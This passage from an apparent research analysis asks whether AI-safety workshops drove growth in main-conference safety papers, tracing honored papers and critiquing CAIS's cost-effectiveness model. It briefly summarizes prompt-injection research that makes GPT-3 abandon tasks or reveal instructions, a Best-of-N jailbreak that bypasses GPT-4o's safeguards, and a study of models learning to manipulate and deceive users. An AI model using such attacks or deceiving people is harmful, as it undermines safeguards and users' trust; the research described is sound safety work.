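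The counts also cover only accepted papers, so safety's share could have risen because researchers submitted more safety papers or because reviewers accepted a higher proportion of them. To find out which, someone could run the same classifier on ICLR's rejected papers and calculate the acceptance rate for safety papers each year.

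## Whether workshop papers went on to the main tracks

To find out which main-track papers began at a workshop, someone has to follow individual papers from a workshop's list into the proceedings of a later conference, because counts of main-track papers don't show where the papers first appeared.

### Eleven honored papers

Papers that organizers chose for a prize or a talk are the easiest to follow. The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop named five in 2024. The public announcements identify only three of the ten best papers from the 2022 Machine Learning Safety workshop, and one of these, the paper on beating Go programs, is a presumed winner. For SoLaR 2023, the sample is the best-paper talk and the two contributed orals.

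The table lists the main track that later published each paper and that track's submission deadline. A dash means there appears to be no main-track version.

| Workshop | Paper | Main track | Submissions closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine Learning Safety, 9 December 2022 | *Ignore Previous Prompt* | – | – |
| | *All's Well That Ends Well* | – | – |
| | *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs* | ICML 2023 | 26 January 2023 |
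| SoLaR, 16 December 2023 | attacking GPT-4 through rare languages | – | – |
| | *Social Contract AI* | – | – |
| | dataset of subtle misogyny | – | – |
| Mechanistic interpretability, 27 July 2024 | *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts* | ICLR 2025 | 1 October 2024 |
| | *InversionView* | NeurIPS 2024 | 22 May 2024 |
| | *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* | NeurIPS 2024 | 22 May 2024 |
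| | *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* | – | – |
| | *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning* | NeurIPS 2024 | 22 May 2024 |

Five of the eleven papers reached a main track. Four came from the interpretability workshop and none from SoLaR, though the misogyny dataset appeared in the *Findings* volume of ACL 2024, a language-processing conference.

Three of the five papers had already gone to NeurIPS when their authors entered them for the interpretability workshop, because the NeurIPS main track closed a week before the workshop's deadline of 29 May. The workshops for the other two, the Go paper and the first-prize interpretability paper, met before the papers were submitted to the conferences that accepted them. The first-prize group already had a closely related paper, on how language models represent concepts as directions, in the main program of the ICML that hosted the workshop.

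The sample is small and uneven, omitting seven of the ten award winners from 2022 and at least 13 of SoLaR's 16 spotlights. Reviewers also liked the honored papers best, so these would probably do better in a main track than other workshop papers. The dashes are less certain than the other entries because authors sometimes change a paper's title between venues.

Even a reliable rate would need a baseline. If a third of all machine learning workshop papers eventually reach a main track, the same rate for safety papers would be unremarkable. Someone could calculate the baseline by matching papers from several unrelated workshops, such as those on robot learning or time series, against later proceedings. Many of the paper lists are on OpenReview, but the matching would have to compare authors and abstracts as well as titles.

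### A paper that changed on the way to ICML

Tony Wang and nine co-authors trained a program to beat KataGo, one of the strongest programs for the board game Go. Their program played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned to exploit its mistakes, without learning to play Go well.

In the autumn 2022 version, the attacking program won by tricking KataGo into ending the game too early, when the scoring rules favored the attacker. Amateurs could easily beat the attacker. Some Go players objected that the trick relied on a technicality in the rules computers use for scoring.

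The ICML version reports a different attack, which won more than 97% of games against KataGo playing at superhuman strength. The attacker leads KataGo to blunder over a large group of stones, and strong human players can learn to use the method without a computer. The title changed accordingly, from "Professional-Level" to "Superhuman".

The group showed an early version in December and had a much stronger one by the following summer, which is consistent with the idea that a workshop helps a paper mature. But the group had also put the early version online, where anyone could criticize it. Its authors included Russell and Sergey Levine, two senior Berkeley professors who did not need a workshop to get advice. The workshop may have helped, but there is no good way to tell how much from the two versions alone.

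### A paper that stayed at the workshop

In *Ignore Previous Prompt*, Perez and Ribeiro (2022) observed that companies were putting language models into customer-facing products without having studied how hostile users might abuse them. They built PromptInject, a tool that assembles test inputs from interchangeable parts, such as the developer's instructions and the attacker's text. By changing one part at a time, a tester can see which features of an input make GPT-3 abandon its task or reveal its instructions. They released the code with the paper.

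One catalog lists Perez and Ribeiro's paper under the NeurIPS 2022 workshops, and AE Studio, which published it, still gives the workshop award as the paper's main distinction. The authors may never have submitted it to a main track. They worked for a software consultancy and didn't need publications for tenure. The results would also have aged quickly, because OpenAI released ChatGPT the same month the paper appeared. The paper may also have been rejected, which would not necessarily have left a public record.

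Although the paper did not appear in a main track, it remains one of the standard early references on prompt injection, the practice of slipping instructions into text that a model will process. Main-track papers on attacking language models became common over the next few years, and some of them built on this work. Tracking a single paper from venue to venue misses this influence. A citation count would capture some of it, but would also include citations the paper would have received as a preprint without any workshop.

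### Why the order of events proves little

The 2022 workshop accepted *Interpretability in the Wild*, a study of GPT-2 small, and ICLR published it in 2023, so it appears to have moved from the workshop to a main track.

Kevin Wang and four co-authors examined how the model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They identified groups of attention heads that together find the names in the sentence, discount the one that appears twice, and output the other. They checked this by disabling other parts of the network and seeing whether the behavior remained.

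The deadline for ICLR 2023 papers was 28 September 2022. According to the ML Safety Newsletter, the workshop's deadline was 30 September, so the authors had already submitted to the main track by then. ICLR's reviewers had written their reviews by the time the workshop met in December. Jacob Steinhardt, one of the authors, also helped organize the workshop, so the group already had access to the people it would have met there.

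At least four other posters from the workshop are in ICLR's 2023 proceedings: *Semantic Uncertainty*, *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, *Canary in a Coalmine* and *Part-Based Models Improve Adversarial Robustness*, which Nicholas Carlini, another organizer, co-wrote. All five papers were submitted to ICLR before the workshop, so matching titles across the two programs would wrongly suggest that they moved from the workshop to the main track within months.

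The interpretability workshop's organizers made such overlaps more likely in 2025 by announcing that "Papers under review for NeurIPS are welcome" (Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, August 2025). NeurIPS had closed main-track submissions in May, and the workshop took submissions until 22 August. The workshop met on 7 December, after authors had received their main-track decisions, so nothing that happened there could have affected whether the main track accepted a paper.

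A workshop can still help a paper that is already under review. In 2024, authors who presented in Vienna in late July could use the feedback they heard to answer their NeurIPS reviewers in August and to correct mistakes in the final version. The dates would not show either use.

Even when a workshop paper later reaches the main track, both sets of reviewers may simply have recognized good work. The fairest test would compare papers that a workshop narrowly accepted with papers it narrowly rejected. The two groups would be of similar quality, so a difference in their later success would be decent evidence that the workshop mattered. Workshop organizers have the necessary scores but seldom publish them.

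### CAIS's estimate of what its programs achieved

In 2023, CAIS released models of the cost-effectiveness of its programs for professional researchers: the 2022 workshop, the ML Safety Social in New Orleans and the Trojan Detection Challenge. The models estimate how much the programs changed what participants would work on for the rest of their careers, but they do not track what happened to papers.

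CAIS was therefore rating itself, since it commissioned the models and its director gave guidance early on and checked some results later. The published account describes the numbers as a starting point for discussion and adds that CAIS does not necessarily endorse them fully.

The unit is the quality-adjusted research year (QARY). One QARY is a year's work on adversarial robustness by a research scientist of average ability. The model calculates the expected QARYs for each participant as follows:

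QARYs = scientist-equivalence × ability × the integral, from year 0 to year 60, of (research time × relevance × productivity × time discount × probability of staying in AI)

The benefit of a program is the total with the program minus the total without it. Cost-effectiveness is the benefit divided by the cost in millions of dollars.

The published account gives a simple example of a program that costs $100,000 and has 100 participants. Without the program, each participant would spend 60 years on research with no relevance to safety. With it, their research has a relevance of 0.01, so each produces 60 × 0.01 = 0.6 QARYs. The program produces 60 QARYs in total, or 600 per million dollars.

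For the real workshop, the main inputs were these:

- The cost was about $110,000, of which $100,000 went on awards. CAIS probably did pay for the prizes, then, since the model treats them as a cost of the program.
- The cost per participant was about $200, which implies roughly 550 people. Someone who watched one complete presentation counted as an attendee.
- A professor's time was worth ten times a research scientist's, and an engineer's or doctoral student's a tenth. The model raised the students' weight to an average of 0.67 after graduation.
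- Everyone had average ability.
- Research a year from now was worth 20% less than research today.
- Participants' research became slightly more relevant after the workshop. Over the long term, the three programs raised relevance by around 0.05 to 0.1, where adversarial robustness is 1.

The table shows the results, with two hypothetical programs and two baselines for comparison. One baseline is paying a scientist to work on Trojans for one year, and the other is paying a doctoral student to do so for five.

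| Program | Cost | QARYs gained | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine Learning Safety workshop | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| ML Safety Social | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |
| Trojan Detection Challenge | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| Hypothetical workshop with $75,000 less in awards | $35,000 | 250 | 7,000 |
| Hypothetical prize for work on power-averse AI | $50,000 | 490 | 9,900 |
| Baseline: scientist | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
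| Baseline: doctoral student | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |

On these figures, the workshop was about 19 times as cost-effective as paying a talented scientist directly. Most of the advantage comes from its low cost, at $200 per participant compared with $500,000 for the scientist. This outweighs the scientist's advantages in the model, where they are ten times as able as the average participant and change subject much more completely.

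### The assumptions behind the result

The published account adds its assumptions one at a time. With the workshop's real cost and attendance and the simple example's other numbers, the benefit is 340 QARYs. Weighting people by their jobs raises it to 710, largely because so many participants were professors. Replacing the 0.01 gain in relevance with the more detailed assumptions raises it to 5,200. Accounting for productivity, people leaving the field and the time discount then lowers it to 360, mostly because of the time discount.

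The discount of 20% a year is debatable. Its rationale is that research fields often grow exponentially at first, so early work attracts more people. If mechanistic interpretability had started a year sooner, for instance, it might now have 20% more researchers. Others think the most useful safety work has to wait for more advanced models, which would make later research worth more. The choice hardly affects the ranking of these three programs, because all of them try to change research immediately.

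The gain in relevance is a bigger problem because the benefit is roughly proportional to it. A workshop that changed nobody's research would have close to zero benefit, however many professors attended. The modelers asked practitioners what participants worked on and how much the program might have changed it, then adjusted the answers to make them consistent. They concede that this is "not a robust method for estimating such an important parameter". They estimate that two plausible views of how relevant different subjects are could lead to final results that differ by a factor of more than a thousand.

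The assumed changes are small. In the model of the Trojan competition, half of the scientists, professors and doctoral students who entered were already doing Trojan research, with a relevance of 10, and the other half worked on subjects with a relevance of 0.1, so their average was 5.05. The model then shifts 2% of their research toward Trojans, which raises the average to 5.15. A survey could hardly detect this difference, and nobody could recognize it in a single researcher's list of publications.

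The figure for the social is harder to believe. One reader of the code, who was not sure of having understood it, found that attendees' average relevance rose by about 25%, from 0.206 to 0.257. The social was valued at about half a research year per attendee, counting anyone who stayed for more than five minutes, which the reader found surprisingly high. The reader allowed that the modelers might know of a valuable collaboration that began there, but the published explanation covers the social in less detail than the workshop.

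The model also gives reason to doubt the value of the prizes. Cutting $75,000 from the awards would have reduced the workshop's estimated benefit from 360 to 250 QARYs, so that money bought 110 QARYs, or about 1,500 per million dollars. The remaining $35,000 bought about 7,000 per million. If the model is roughly right, the organizers could have run three workshops with the smaller awards for the price of one and gained twice as much. This comparison depends less on the disputed gain in relevance, which is similar in both versions, but it depends on how many fewer people would have submitted papers for a smaller prize, which the modelers set partly by intuition.

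The modelers did not mean any of this to predict publications. A professor who turned to safety after the workshop would add to the QARYs whether she published at NeurIPS or on a forum. The estimate is useful mainly because it states clearly what the workshop would have to have done to be worth its cost. To test it, the modelers recommend comparing participants' research before and after the program with that of a similar group who did not take part.

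### What organizers and authors have reported

First-hand accounts of the workshops contain little about changes in anyone's research. The departments of two winning groups, at the University of Oxford and Saarland University, announced the awards, and Oxford's also summarized the research. AE Studio displays its award above the paper's summary. The clearest benefit to these authors was recognition. It may well have helped them get jobs, funding or readers, but the announcements don't cover that.

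Organizers have made only modest claims about the effects of workshops. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop Happening at ICML 2024*, Neel Nanda hoped that the meeting would help to build the field and spread recent results, but he used the phrase "lagging indicator", which implies that the research had become respectable before the workshop was held. The practitioners whose guesses CAIS used in its model also expected only a slight shift in participants' research.

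Training programs report their results more readily. MATS lists a paper's acceptance at NeurIPS workshops among the notable achievements of its summer 2024 group. The paper examines how language models learn to manipulate and deceive when developers train them on user feedback. It later appeared at ICLR 2025, but ICLR had closed its submissions before the workshops met, so this is another case in which the workshop came first only because its decisions were quicker.

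MATS also credits the group with contributions to a paper on debate that won a best-paper award at ICML 2024. The credit is puzzling because ICML stopped taking submissions in early February, months before a summer program could have begun, though some participants may have worked on the paper earlier.

The debate paper is linked to the 2022 safety workshop through Samuel Bowman, who co-wrote both it and the 2022 poster that found debate unhelpful for hard reading questions. The poster used arguments written by people. In the later study, language models did the arguing, and debate helped the judges answer correctly. The same line of research thus went from a negative workshop result to one of the main track's most honored papers in two years. A search for the poster's title would not reveal this connection. However, Bowman was already committed to the subject and would very likely have continued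 without the workshop.

### Other explanations for the rise after 2023

Safety's share of accepted papers at the three conferences nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024. At least four developments besides the workshops could explain the increase, and they overlapped in time.

The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 is the most obvious candidate. It gave researchers an everyday example of a system that could be useful and misbehave, and it made safety research easier to justify to reviewers. The description of the 2024 NeurIPS workshop *Safe Generative AI* cites the safety concerns that products such as ChatGPT had raised over the previous two years as a reason for the meeting. The organizers also claim that no workshop had focused on the topic in that time, which seems to conflict with SoLaR's 2023 edition on language models.

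ChatGPT can't fully explain the growth in safety papers. Perez and Ribeiro had attacked GPT-3 before ChatGPT's release, and *Interpretability in the Wild* used GPT-2. Researchers were already studying language models, and this might have produced many more safety papers even if OpenAI had never released a public chatbot. Safety could then have grown simply because language models took up more of every conference. To test this, one could count the papers about language models each year and work out what share of them concern safety. If that share stayed flat while the number of language-model papers rose sharply, the growth in safety papers needs no separate explanation.

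Distinguishing a ChatGPT effect from a general interest in language models is harder, but the models that researchers used provide some evidence. Meta released the Llama models in 2023, which gave university groups capable models whose internal workings they could examine and alter. Two projects on MATS's list show the difference between research that needs downloadable models and research that doesn't. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, which requires only ordinary access to a commercial product, submits many slightly altered versions of a forbidden request until one succeeds. With 10,000 attempts, it got past GPT-4o's safeguards 89% of the time. *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks* tested attacks on more than 40 downloadable models that accept both text and images, and found that an attack built for one hardly ever worked on others. If most of the new safety papers of 2024 needed downloadable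 models, access to open models would deserve more credit than public excitement about ChatGPT.

New money arrived too early to match the growth in safety's share of papers neatly. A single issue of the ML Safety Newsletter in 2022 advertised $1.125 million in prizes: $100,000 from the workshop, $50,000 for detecting Trojans, $100,000 for judging moral uncertainty, $250,000 for finding tasks at which larger models do worse, and $625,000 for forecasting world events. That total excludes a competition by FTX's Future Fund with prizes of up to $1.5 million each. Safety's share of papers grew fastest after FTX, one of the movement's largest funders, collapsed that November.

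Other funders remained, and money can take years to affect publications. A student who received a fellowship in 2022 might not have had a main-track paper until 2024. But a growing majority of safety papers have no visible tie to safety organizations or their funders, so targeted grants are unlikely to have paid for most of the increase. MATS supported about 90 researchers with 40 mentors in summer 2024, and the papers it has led are a small fraction of the total. Its indirect influence could be greater if its graduates went on to supervise students elsewhere or write papers that others extended.

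Hiring by AI companies could have increased the number of safety papers in two ways. Companies that employ more safety researchers may publish more papers, and doctoral students may choose subjects in which they expect to find jobs. Google DeepMind's employees helped write about 5% of the safety papers at the three conferences, so the direct effect of any one employer was limited. The effect on students could be large, but researchers couldn't measure it from the papers alone. They would have to compare the number of advertised safety jobs with the subjects that students chose a year or two later. Hiring might also reduce the number of papers, because employers sometimes keep their results private.

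The topics that grew are some evidence that the workshops were not the main cause of the growth. The 2022 organizers asked for work on systemic safety and on agents that accept correction, but neither became a major main-track topic. The growth came largely from attacks on language models and methods for training them, which new models would have encouraged anyway. However, the organizers had also asked for work on robustness and alignment, which is some evidence the other way.

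Timing alone will not separate these causes, because ChatGPT, open models and a surge of hiring all came within about a year. A more promising study would take everyone who submitted a paper to a NeurIPS workshop in 2022, on any subject, and record how much of their work concerned safety before and after. If the safety workshop mattered, its authors should have moved further toward safety than authors at, say, a workshop on robustness in sequence models, who saw the same chatbots and job market. Authors who chose the safety workshop were probably more interested in safety to begin with, so the study would also need to compare them with people whose papers the workshop rejected.
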